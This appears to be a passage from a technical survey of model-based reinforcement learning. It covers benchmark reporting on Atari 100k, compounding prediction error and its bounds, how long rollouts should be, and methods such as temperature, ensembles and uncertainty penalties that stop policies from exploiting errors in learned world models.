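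The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean and the median. It averages the middle half of the scores, so if an agent has five runs in each of 26 games, it averages about 65 of the 130 scores. Very high scores in one game can't dominate it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended it mainly because it varies less from one set of runs to the next.

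That variation is a serious problem on Atari 100k, where most papers had used only three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran five model-free agents 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied widely. It took about 25 runs per game to establish from medians that one agent was 25 per cent better than another, and 100 runs to establish a 10 per cent difference. Small samples also biased the median. For SPR, the bias with five runs was more than a third of its real advantage over the next agent.

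The published medians favoured Kielak's retuned Rainbow over van Hasselt's, but given the analysis's 100 runs of each, van Hasselt's may well be better. The 13–13 counts against SimPLe also come from few runs, and a repeat could easily have given 15–11 either way.

Papers also differ in what they measure. CURL, another model-free agent, appeared to beat data-efficient Rainbow because the CURL paper reported something close to the agent's best score during training instead of its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored data-efficient Rainbow the same way, it did far better than CURL.

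The human reference score also varies. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) puts the human score in Pong at 14.6, while Kielak puts it at 9.3, and both attribute their figures to Mnih and co-workers. SimPLe's score of 12.8 is slightly below human level by the first figure (a human-normalized score of 0.95) and above it by the second (1.12).

Published summaries need checking. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for EfficientZero V2, but the game-by-game scores they list give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23. Their table also lists DreamerV3's Pong score as 18, while *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports −4, probably because the two papers used results from different versions of the agent.

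Reporting has improved since 2021. For example, *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives all three averages with confidence intervals, and the probability that its agent beats each competing agent on a randomly chosen game.

There was also a risk that years of work on the same 26 games had produced agents that work well only on those games. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games, with sticky actions. BBF and DQN both scored much lower there, which suggests that those games are harder. On both sets, BBF roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much data, and the team found no sign that BBF was specialised to the benchmark.

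### Dreamer outside Atari 100k

Atari 100k tests one kind of task with one amount of data. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on over 150 tasks in eight domains. They compared it with the best published agents for each domain and with PPO, using the same PPO settings in every domain. The table gives the results for the seven domains other than Atari 100k.

| Domain | Tasks | Real steps | DreamerV3 | Strong specialised agent | PPO |
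|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, median score | 57 | 200 million | 830% | MuZero, 693% | 180% |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million | 66.0 | PPG, 64.9 | 42.8 |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 30 | 100 million | 71.4% | IMPALA, 66.3% with 1 billion steps | 35.9% |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million | 861 | DrQ-v2, 770 | 94 |
| Robot control from sensor readings | 18 | 500,000 | 871 | DMPO, 801 | 94 |
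| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | Varies | 66% | Boot DQN, 60% | 49% |
| Minecraft, items on the way to a diamond | 1 | 100 million | 9.1 | IMPALA, 7.1 | 5.1 |

All the rivals in this table except MuZero are model-free. DreamerV3 beat them in every domain without separate tuning for each one. This is probably the best evidence that a world model can save real experience on a wide range of tasks. The result in DMLab is especially clear, since IMPALA had ten times as much data. Hafner and colleagues note, however, that the designers of IMPALA were not trying to save data.

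Some of the other margins are small. In ProcGen, DreamerV3 was about one point ahead, based on a single run per game. It also led BSuite overall but failed the exploration tests, scoring 0.01 against 0.68 for Boot DQN, an agent designed to explore.

DreamerV3's "single configuration" also varies somewhat between benchmarks. The learning rate, loss weights and similar settings are fixed, but the robot-control agents have 12 million parameters and the others 200 million. Training ranges from 32 replayed steps per real step in Minecraft to 1,024 in BSuite. Hafner and colleagues chose these values to suit the available data and computing time. They found that larger networks and more replay each reduced the real experience DreamerV3 needed, so these choices affect the comparison.

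Wang and colleagues compared agents on 20 control tasks after only 50,000 or 100,000 interactions, using sensor readings as input. The model-free agent SAC averaged 552 and DreamerV3 averaged 517. With images as input and twice the data, DreamerV3 averaged 499 and the best model-free agent 437. EfficientZero V2 scored highest in both settings, with 723 from sensor readings and 726 from images. A world model may be more useful when the agent first has to work out from pixels what is going on, but two sets of tasks with three runs each aren't enough to establish this.

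### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison requires tuning each agent for the amount of data in the test, with similar effort spent on each. The first comparison between SimPLe and Rainbow didn't meet this standard, and three simple changes were enough to reverse its result.

Comparing agents by updates per real step can be misleading, because one update may use many more examples than another. EfficientZero makes 1.2 updates per real step and BBF makes 8, but EfficientZero's batches are eight times as large, so both learn from a similar number of examples per real step. For an agent with a world model, the count also includes imagined examples.

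Comparing agents at the same network size isn't necessarily fair, because SR-SPR works best with a small network and BBF with a large one. A better comparison would give each agent the size that works best for it, within the same limit on computation.

**Computation** includes training the world model and any search during play, and it is hard to measure. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* puts EfficientZero at 0.6 GPU-days per game, while Schwarzer and colleagues describe a run of 8.5 hours on four GPUs (1.4 GPU-days) and 512 processor cores. BBF took 10 hours on half a GPU and one processor core.

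The agents also have to be compared under the same conditions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* lists several differences among the Atari 100k agents. EfficientZero and IRIS restart games early, which gives them more varied data. EfficientZero, IRIS, SPR and TWM use information about lost lives, but SimPLe and DreamerV3 do not. IRIS also has a special exploration setting for Freeway, where it scored 31 and DreamerV3 scored 0.

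The most direct test would be to train the same learner twice, once on replayed experience and once on imagined experience, with the same number of updates. Kielak cites an experiment of this kind by Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), who gave DQN 100 imagined steps for every real one in six Atari games. The imagined steps helped no more than the same amount of extra training on replayed data. But their world model was an early one, and Kaiser and colleagues estimate that SimPLe later scored more than three times as high in Asterix. The experiment would be worth repeating with a current world model.

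## Why do small prediction errors grow, and how far ahead can a model be trusted?

Imagined experience is useful only while it resembles the real task, and the resemblance usually fades with every step. Once a model uses its own predictions as input, as SimPLe's does within a few steps, it also takes in the mistakes in them. That input may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse. Researchers call this compounding error.

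*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives an example from Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each target has a bullseye, a white dot that moves back and forth across it. Talvitie's model receives only the current image, which doesn't show which way the dot is moving when it is in the centre. The model can predict everything else perfectly, and no model of its type has a lower error one step ahead. But when it runs on its own output, it soon draws a bullseye wrongly, producing a target that never occurs in the real game. It hasn't been trained on such images, so it makes more mistakes around the first one. Within a few steps whole targets tend to disappear, and an agent can't learn to shoot at them.

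Another model of the same type made the same errors on real images but gave sensible predictions for impossible ones, and its targets survived. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will do in a long rollout. *SmallWorlds* (2025) reports something similar for MoSim, whose error was relatively low over short horizons but then grew exponentially, while the errors of three other models grew much less.

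### From prediction error to lost return

By the simulation lemma, the classic result on this problem, a policy's return in the model is close to its real return if the model's one-step predictions are nearly right in the situations the policy reaches. The possible gap between the two returns grows with the one-step error and with the number of steps that matter. That number is roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it is about 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

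Timor and colleagues prove a version that separates errors in the predicted reward from errors in the dynamics, meaning the predicted next state. If J is a policy's real return and Ĵ its return in the model, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)) ]

- ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward, over all states and actions.
- ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and the real next state after one step from the same state and action.
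- L_f limits how much the dynamics amplify differences. If two state–action pairs differ by 1 in total, the next states differ by at most L_f.
- L_r is the same limit for the reward.
- L_π is the same limit for the policy. If two states differ by 1, the chosen actions differ by at most L_π.

The bound assumes a deterministic environment and policy, and it holds only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is less than 1.

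The proof bounds the error one step at a time. Suppose the predicted state is off by d. The policy's action is then off by up to L_π d, so the next state is off by up to L_f (1 + L_π) d, plus a new error of up to ε_dyn. With L_f = 0.6 and L_π = 0.5, the factor L_f (1 + L_π) is 0.9. If ε_dyn is 0.01, the state is off by at most 0.01 after one step, 0.019 after two and about 0.027 after three, and the error never exceeds 0.1. If the factor were 1.1, the error could reach about 11.6 after 50 steps.

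The table completes the example with L_r = 1, both one-step errors at 0.01, and rewards of at most 1 per step.

| Discount factor | Reward term | Dynamics term | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 13.6 | 100 |

The dynamics term is much larger because a wrong reward affects only one step, while a wrong state also affects the states after it. The total possible error rises from 11 to 15 per cent of the maximum return when the agent looks further ahead.

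Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 small test problems where they could calculate all the constants. It held every time but was usually much larger than the actual gap, with a median ratio of about 65. In a few cases the gap came within 0.1 per cent of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 could greatly underestimate the gap.

A developer can't use the bound to predict an agent's score or choose a rollout length, because it depends on worst-case errors and constants that nobody can measure for a large network. Its condition probably also fails in many games. In Pong, for example, a one-pixel difference in the ball's position can determine whether the paddle hits it, so L_f is large, and Timor and colleagues leave that case open.

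The bound is still useful for deciding what to improve. A representation in which similar states lead to similar next states limits the growth of errors, provided it doesn't make each prediction much worse. Learning the dynamics is also likely to take more data than learning the reward. In a synthetic test, ten times more data cut the reward error by a factor of nine but the dynamics error by only about a fifth. However, the bound is not a guide to how much data to collect for each. Timor and colleagues derived a formula for dividing a budget between the two kinds of data, but with the bound's own constants it was off by a factor of about 2,000 in a set of control problems.

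### Noisy rewards and biased rewards

Timor and colleagues also analysed how reward errors affect Reinforce, the rule that trains DreamerV3's actor. If each reward contains an independent random error that is zero on average, the policy update is still correct on average. The errors only make updates more variable, and the upper bound on this extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

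This is useful when people have to supply the rewards, for example by rating a robot's attempts. Paying twice as much for more careful ratings is worthwhile only if it more than halves the variance of the noise. Otherwise, it is better to buy cheaper ratings for more rollouts.

Averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove systematic errors. Suppose the reward head in a Pong model adds 0.1 whenever the paddle sits in a corner. Every rollout that visits the corner contains the same error, so each update pushes the policy towards the corner. A bias does no harm if the policy can't influence it, such as an extra 0.1 on every step of a fixed-length rollout. A trained reward head gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so its errors are likely to be mostly systematic, and training the policy longer inside the model can't correct them.

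### Is the loss function to blame?

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that learned models' bad reputation for compounding error is partly due to confusion. According to the simulation lemma, the error as a share of the maximum return grows only linearly with the horizon. Almost all methods that learn from single transitions, including many model-free ones, do at least as badly. When the task is to find a good policy rather than evaluate a given one, the errors of popular model-free methods often grow with the square of the horizon.

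But the lemma measures one-step error as the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state. Maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability the model gives to what happened, makes this difference small if there is enough data and the model can represent the true dynamics. Many world models instead predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one, which doesn't guarantee a small difference in probabilities. A Pong frame without the ball is very close to the real frame by squared distance, yet the game would never produce it during a rally. Jiang cites Talvitie's work on such impossible images as evidence.

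Squared distance is a reasonable loss if states that are close together also have similar values. A predicted Pong frame whose background is slightly too dark meets this condition, but one missing the ball does not. The condition also holds in standard linear control problems, where learned models work well in theory and in practice.

Jiang offers this as one possible explanation, but it can't explain every failure. Talvitie's Shooter model predicted probabilities and still failed, because a single image didn't contain the information it needed. SimPLe also predicts a probability for every pixel value, yet bullets vanished from its simulated games. Maximum likelihood gives a guarantee only if the model can represent the environment, and nobody can be sure of that for a complicated game.

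### Training on the model's own predictions

A more direct remedy is to train the model with its own predictions as input and the real next state as the target, so that it learns to recover from its mistakes. Talvitie proves that in a deterministic environment, when the choice of actions doesn't depend on the state, the error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the error in predicted returns than ordinary one-step error does. SimPLe's scheduled sampling applies this remedy gradually.

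In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017) varied how many of a model's training inputs were its own predictions, using ten Atari games. Models trained only on real frames did poorly in most games. Training on longer unbroken runs of predicted frames improved accuracy 100 steps ahead, but often made the first few frames less sharp. Alternating real and predicted frames worked less well than using the same share of predicted frames in one run, because the model received a real frame every other step and so never had to predict more than two steps ahead.

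The remedy can penalise correct predictions if the environment is random. Suppose a coin is tossed once and stays as it lands, and the recorded experience shows heads. A perfect model gives heads and tails equal probability, so its own rollout may draw tails. It then correctly predicts that the coin will stay tails, but training penalises it because the recording shows heads. Jiang finds a related flaw in a simplified version of MuZero's loss, which compares predicted and recorded rewards over several steps. In a small random environment, a wrong model that always predicts a reward of ½ has an expected loss of ¼, while the true model has a loss of ½.

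Training a model on its own predictions can reduce these errors substantially. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of robot tasks on sequences in which its own predictions gradually replaced the real states, and compared it with the same network trained to predict only one step ahead. After 100 steps, images decoded from the first model's predictions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 decibels, compared with 15.5 for the one-step model, so their squared error was roughly nine times smaller. On a set of long simulated tasks, policies trained in the first model succeeded in 71.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 61.4 per cent for those trained in the one-step model.

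Developers of interactive video models have the same problem. One method, diffusion forcing, adds noise to the past frames during training. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) describes it as widely used against drift in long videos. Another method, self-forcing, trains the model on video it has generated. *LIVE* (2026) points out that real frames with added noise still differ from a model's mistakes, and that self-forcing slows the build-up of errors only up to a point. Quality still declines once a video runs longer than those used in training. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies for compounding error are useful but none eliminates it.

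### How long should a rollout be?

Because prediction errors grow, an agent has to stop its rollouts at some point. SimPLe and Dreamer start short rollouts from real situations in the replay buffer. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls these branched rollouts. They let an agent learn a task that lasts 1,000 steps even if the model is reliable for only ten.

Janner and colleagues derive a bound for rollouts of k steps. With two of its terms combined, it reads

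real return ≥ return in branched rollouts − 2 r_max [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's one-step error under the current policy, and ε_π measures how much that policy differs from the one that collected the data. The ε_π term shrinks as rollouts get longer, because they depend less on the states the old policy visited. The ε_m term grows with every step. One more step is therefore worthwhile as long as γᵏ ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, 11 steps if it is 90 per cent of ε_π, and zero if the two are equal.

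These numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Under a more cautious version of the bound, which assumes that the model gets much worse as the policy changes, it is always best not to use the model. Janner and colleagues justify the version above with measurements showing that model error grew more slowly as the policy changed when the model was trained on more data. The proof also treats each state as the product of a single model rollout when several contribute, an oversight identified in *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020).

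In experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts already gave much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough to run for 200 steps, but policies trained on rollouts that long did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. The small differences between SimPLe's 25-, 50- and 100-step rollouts fit this pattern.

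Short rollouts also make the agent rely more on its value estimate for what comes after the cut-off. This can fail badly when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) removed all prediction errors by replacing the learned model in existing methods with the true dynamics, and the methods failed completely on most tasks.

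Their explanation is that the agent can reach some states only on the last step of a rollout. Training uses the estimated values of those states as targets but never corrects them, and the policy learns to steer towards the most overestimated ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had proved that a similar failure was possible in a simple case. In the experiments, rewards would have had to be around 100 million to justify the estimated values, but they stayed below 10. An agent that keeps collecting real experience should be less vulnerable, because it can visit the overestimated states and learn their actual values.

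When the data are fixed, much longer rollouts can work better. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained 100 models on the same recordings and stopped each rollout when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the real data. Rollouts often lasted 64 to 512 steps. The average score on 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking robots was 80.1, close to the best rival's 83.6. A stricter limit on disagreement made rollouts much shorter and lowered the average score to 22.5, because the agent overestimated values. The long rollouts also required layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the predictions in one test diverged after about ten steps.

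Disagreement at a single step can miss errors that build up slowly. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*) therefore also add up the uncertainty along each rollout and stop the rollout when the total gets too high. They separate randomness in the environment from uncertainty in the model, and remove the effect of the model's uncertainty from the predictions. This allowed substantially longer rollouts on standard simulated-robot tasks.

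With rules like these, the length of a rollout depends on where it starts and where the policy goes, so a model can run for hundreds of steps through familiar situations and stop almost at once in unfamiliar ones. The tests used readings of the robots' positions and speeds rather than images, and even then Ni and colleagues' method did poorly at steering a four-legged robot through mazes, averaging 28.8 compared with 64.9 for the best model-based rival. The team attributes this to recordings that covered too little of the task, contacts that are hard to predict, and rare rewards.

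## How does a policy come to exploit the model it trains in?

Prediction errors build up over a rollout under any policy, but model exploitation also requires an optimiser. Training compares many behaviours inside the world model and moves the policy towards those with the highest predicted return. A predicted return may be high because the behaviour is good or because the model overestimates the return, and nothing inside the model distinguishes the two cases.

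Selecting the policy with the highest predicted return is enough to exploit the model's errors. Suppose 100 policies would each earn exactly 10 points in the real game, and the model's estimates of these returns have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The errors roughly cancel out across all 100 policies, but the highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average. With 10,000 policies it will be about 13.9, because a larger search finds larger errors even when the model is equally accurate.

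Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explain why the usual safeguards against over-fitting don't stop a policy from exploiting its model. A developer can check the model's predictions on held-back recordings, but that only tests situations like the recorded ones. Policy training then steers the agent towards situations with little data, where the model is more likely to be wrong. In their experiments with Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, a round of policy training with a single learned model raised the policy's estimated performance while its real performance fell.

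A better model reduces the problem but rarely removes it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. They prove that if training can adjust a policy freely, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in trivial cases or when the model ranks all policies correctly. The idea behind the proof is that unless the same small changes improve the return in both the model and the environment for every policy, some change raises it in one and lowers it in the other.

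Such a reversal may be too small to matter, and the paper gives an upper limit on its size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most one percentage point. The reversal is then at most 0.8 points out of a possible 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 3.2 out of 20 when γ is 0.95. When γ is 0.99, it can reach 50 out of 100. These are worst cases for environments with finitely many states and actions. This measure of error is very strict for video, because a deterministic model that draws a ball one pixel off gives the correct frame a probability of zero.

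### The monsters that never fired

The standard example of model exploitation comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It uses a task from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent can only step left, step right or stay put. The return is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved when the agent averages 750 steps over 100 games, or about 20 seconds per game according to the interactive version of the paper.

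The agent has three parts:

- An image encoder, a variational autoencoder, compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 64 numbers.
- A recurrent predictor, an LSTM, takes the code and the action, updates its memory, and gives a probability distribution for the next code. It also predicts whether the agent is about to die.
- A controller with only 1,088 weights computes the action from the code and the predictor's memory.

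In their basic procedure, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained the encoder and then the predictor on the recordings, and kept the resulting world model fixed. They trained the controller entirely inside it with an evolution strategy, which plays 16 games with each of 64 sets of weights and generates the next 64 sets from the more successful ones. In a companion experiment with a racing game, they trained the controller in the real game and used the world model only to supply its inputs.

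In early attempts at the Doom task, the controller learned movements that kept the monsters in the model from ever firing during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller receives the predictor's internal memory, which is like letting a player access the game engine's memory. Evolution can therefore find movements that push the predictor's memory into states that produce no fireballs, even though no such trick exists in the real game.

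Their remedy was to make the model more random. The predictor describes the next code with a weighted mixture of bell curves, which can represent separate possibilities, such as a monster firing or not firing. Before sampling from this mixture, the program raises each weight to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If firing has a weight of 0.1 and not firing 0.9, a temperature of 1.15 raises the chance of firing to 0.13, while a temperature of 0.1 cuts it to about one in 3.5 billion. Higher temperatures also widen the bell curves, so a fireball's path becomes less predictable.

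The table gives the average number of steps survived.

| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model didn't fire, no matter what the agent did. The agent nearly always survived to the end in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, so the agent did better in the real game than in the model. Its real-game score of 1,092 beat the best previously reported result, 820.

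Randomness helps because a trick such as extinguishing a fireball works only if the model responds to it reliably. When monsters sometimes fire anyway, dodging is a better strategy because the controller has to do well across many different outcomes. But with too much randomness, fireballs swerve unpredictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Survival then depends less on what the controller does, so evolution has less to select on. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.30 played more cautiously, and its results varied much less from game to game (a standard deviation of 139 steps, compared with 556 at 1.15), but its average barely reached the target.

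The method takes little computation, but finding the right temperature requires testing controllers in the real game. It also can't add behavior that the model lacks. If the model gave firing no weight, the monsters wouldn't fire at any temperature.

### Trying the policy in the real environment

Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds of data collection, which SimPLe and Dreamer use. These rounds also counter exploitation of the model. If a policy learns to stand where the model's monsters never fire, the monsters in the real game will fire during the next round, and the model can learn from that data.

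Tests by Kurutach and colleagues suggest that preventing exploitation completely may be unwise. In one variant, they monitored the policy's true performance and stopped each round of imagined training when it no longer improved. This guarded directly against exploitation, but at least one other method they compared did better. They attribute this to too much caution, which meant that the agent explored little and the model got poor data. A somewhat over-optimistic policy visits states where the model needs correcting.

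The drawback is that the policy has to fail in reality before the model can improve. That is acceptable in a game, but could be dangerous in a car, and it's impossible if the agent has only recordings to learn from. Real play also rarely corrects a model that underrates some behaviour, such as taking the shortcut that the agent missed in Sutton's maze.

### Several models instead of one

Another remedy is to train a group of models, called an ensemble. ME-TRPO, the method of Kurutach and colleagues, trains several networks on the same data, but with different starting weights and the examples in a different order, so each network fills the gaps in the data somewhat differently. At every imagined step, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state, so a policy can't rely on any one network's quirks. Every five updates, the program checks whether the policy has improved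 in at least 70 per cent of the networks. If it hasn't, the program soon ends the round.

ME-TRPO matched leading model-free methods on six simulated robots with about a hundredth of the real data, and results kept improving as the ensemble grew to 20 networks. Picking one network's prediction at random worked better than averaging them all. In one task the policy still over-fitted to the average, presumably because averaging hides disagreement among the networks. These tests used joint angles and speeds rather than images, with a known reward function. Even so, training took between 10 hours and four and a half days on one graphics processor, and most of that time went to the ensemble.

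When there is no chance to collect more data, researchers often use the disagreement more directly, as a reason for pessimism. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that u should measure uncertainty caused by a lack of data, not randomness in the environment. For example, a model can give the exact probabilities of a coin toss even though the outcome is unpredictable.

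Suppose a robot earns one point for every centimetre it moves a block towards a goal, and three models predict the results of two pushes. The standard deviation of their predictions is u, and λ is 1.

| Push | Predictions (cm) | Average reward | u | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.08 | 3.92 |
| Fast | 3, 6, 9 | 6.0 | 2.45 | 3.55 |

The penalty makes the robot push slowly instead of fast. With λ below about 0.84, it would still push fast. The slow push also depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three had wrongly predicted 9 centimetres, u would be zero and the robot would push fast.

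Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real return is at least as high as its return in the penalised model. The required λ is very cautious. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so an error of 0.01 would incur a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward. Nobody can calculate the true error, so MOPO estimates u from the variance its models predict, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

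A similar method called MOReL ends the rollout with a low reward once the uncertainty passes a threshold. According to Yu and colleagues, a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky actions and then return to states where the uncertainty is low.

### Pessimism with images

An ensemble of complete image models would need a lot of memory and computing time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduces LOMPO, a method that avoids this by using one encoder and one decoder and duplicating only the part that predicts the next latent state. Each training step updates one randomly chosen copy, so training takes about as much computation as it would for a single model. In imagined rollouts, LOMPO penalises states when the copies disagree about how probable they are.

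LOMPO was compared with a similar agent without a penalty, using recordings of simulated robots. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

| Task and recordings | With penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, mixed quality | 74.9 | 44.7 |
| Turning a screw, mixed quality | 71.8 | 72.4 |
| Turning a pen in the hand, mixed quality | 82.8 | 5.2 |
| Opening a door, medium and expert play | 95.7 | 0.0 |
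| Opening a door, expert play only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The penalty made no real difference on the screw-turning task but was essential on the pen task. In the last row both agents failed, while an agent that imitated the expert scored 97.4. Recordings of an expert contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them learns little about what happens when an action goes wrong, and a penalty can't supply that information.

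LOMPO also worked on a real robot arm, which had to close a drawer using images from one camera. It learned from 1,000 existing recordings and succeeded in 19 of 25 attempts, while the agent without the penalty never succeeded. In five more attempts the arm pushed the drawer but didn't close it fully. Rafailov and colleagues suspect the reward, which came from a classifier that sometimes mistook a slightly open drawer for a closed one. The penalty covers errors in the predicted motion, so it doesn't protect against a reward that is consistently wrong. This problem is worse when rewards are sparse.

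For larger models, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) recommends training a separate ensemble of small networks to predict the world model's latent states, rather than duplicating the world model. Duplicating a Dreamer-style model can make training unstable, because the encoder is still learning and the states to predict keep changing. Duplicating a large video generator takes too much compute. Pessimism is also used in walking and manipulation research outside image-based learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from recordings.

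### Keeping the policy near the data

A developer can also limit how far the policy moves from the behaviour in the recordings, usually by adding a KL penalty on the difference between the policy's action probabilities and those of a reference policy. The agent then mostly stays in situations covered by the model's training data. Dreamer 4 uses such a constraint. This approach needs no ensemble, which is a considerable advantage when the world model has billions of parameters.

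An agent that stays close to the recorded data may not become much better than whoever made the recordings. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to depart from the recorded behaviour when it is poor or served a different task. Their penalty depends on the model's estimated error rather than on how familiar the behaviour is, so it permits new behaviour where the model seems reliable.

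Planning only a few steps ahead limits exploitation, even without a penalty. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that optimises its next few actions in a latent model and plans again after every real step. On a task with a two-part pendulum, the gap between predicted and actual return was small in 30 test episodes. The paper suggests that errors have little room to accumulate in a short plan and that frequent replanning corrects them. This was only one task, and the paper acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate.

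### Training an agent to find the errors

Developers can train a policy to look for the model's faults rather than wait for one to find them by chance. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) did this in *PROWL* with a 1.3-billion-parameter video model of Minecraft. They first trained the model on recordings of people looking for caves. An adversarial agent then played the real game and earned a reward when the model badly predicted the results of the agent's actions. The reward combined errors in the model's latent codes with errors in the movement on the screen, and it fell for sequences that the model had since learned to predict. The team kept training the model on an equal mix of these failures and the original recordings.

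The agent started as a copy of VPT, a network trained on videos of human players, and a KL penalty kept it near VPT's behaviour. When the penalty was weak, the agent learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large errors but in situations of little use. With a stronger penalty, it found combinations of actions that occurred neither in the recordings nor in VPT's play.

Güzel and colleagues gave another copy of the model the same amount of training on games played by the unchanged VPT, to separate the effect of the search from that of extra training. On 300 recordings of three new tasks, the error in predicted movement fell from 28.2 to 25.6 with ordinary extra training and to 24.6 with the adversarial agent, so most of the gain came from simply having more data. The search helped more on difficult cases, such as 27 new combinations of actions, where the movement error was 9.1 per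 cent lower than with ordinary extra training.

Each setting had only one training run, and the team measured prediction errors rather than the performance of policies trained in the improved model. Policies would probably exploit a model less if it had fewer faults, but the experiment didn't test this. An adversary that looks for any large error may also miss small ones that raise a particular task's reward. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses preferences to repair a model that a policy has exploited.

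### When the models are wrong together

Disagreement between models can reveal errors only if the models make different mistakes. Networks with the same design, training data and image encoder may well make the same mistakes.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger et al., 2026) found a problem of this kind in the recurrent state-space models that Dreamer uses. Over a long rollout, the imagined states tend to drift towards ones that are well represented in the model's training data. In tasks with frequent rewards, these states also seem to be ones with high rewards, so the model may overestimate the reward. The ensemble's predictions agree on these states, so the measured uncertainty can fall even as the rollout moves further from what would really happen. A penalty based on disagreement would then be smallest when it was most needed.

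In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested the warning signal against physical errors. They used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the codes of a fixed image encoder, on a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block across a surface. They trained three predictors, then changed the simulated physics partway through each of 200 rollouts. The predictors forecast one step at a time from real images, so their inputs included the effects of the change. The table compares each result with the same rollout without the change.

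| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Higher friction | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Sudden shove | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |

An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of the rollouts with a slippery floor, compared with 5 per cent when nothing had changed. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent.

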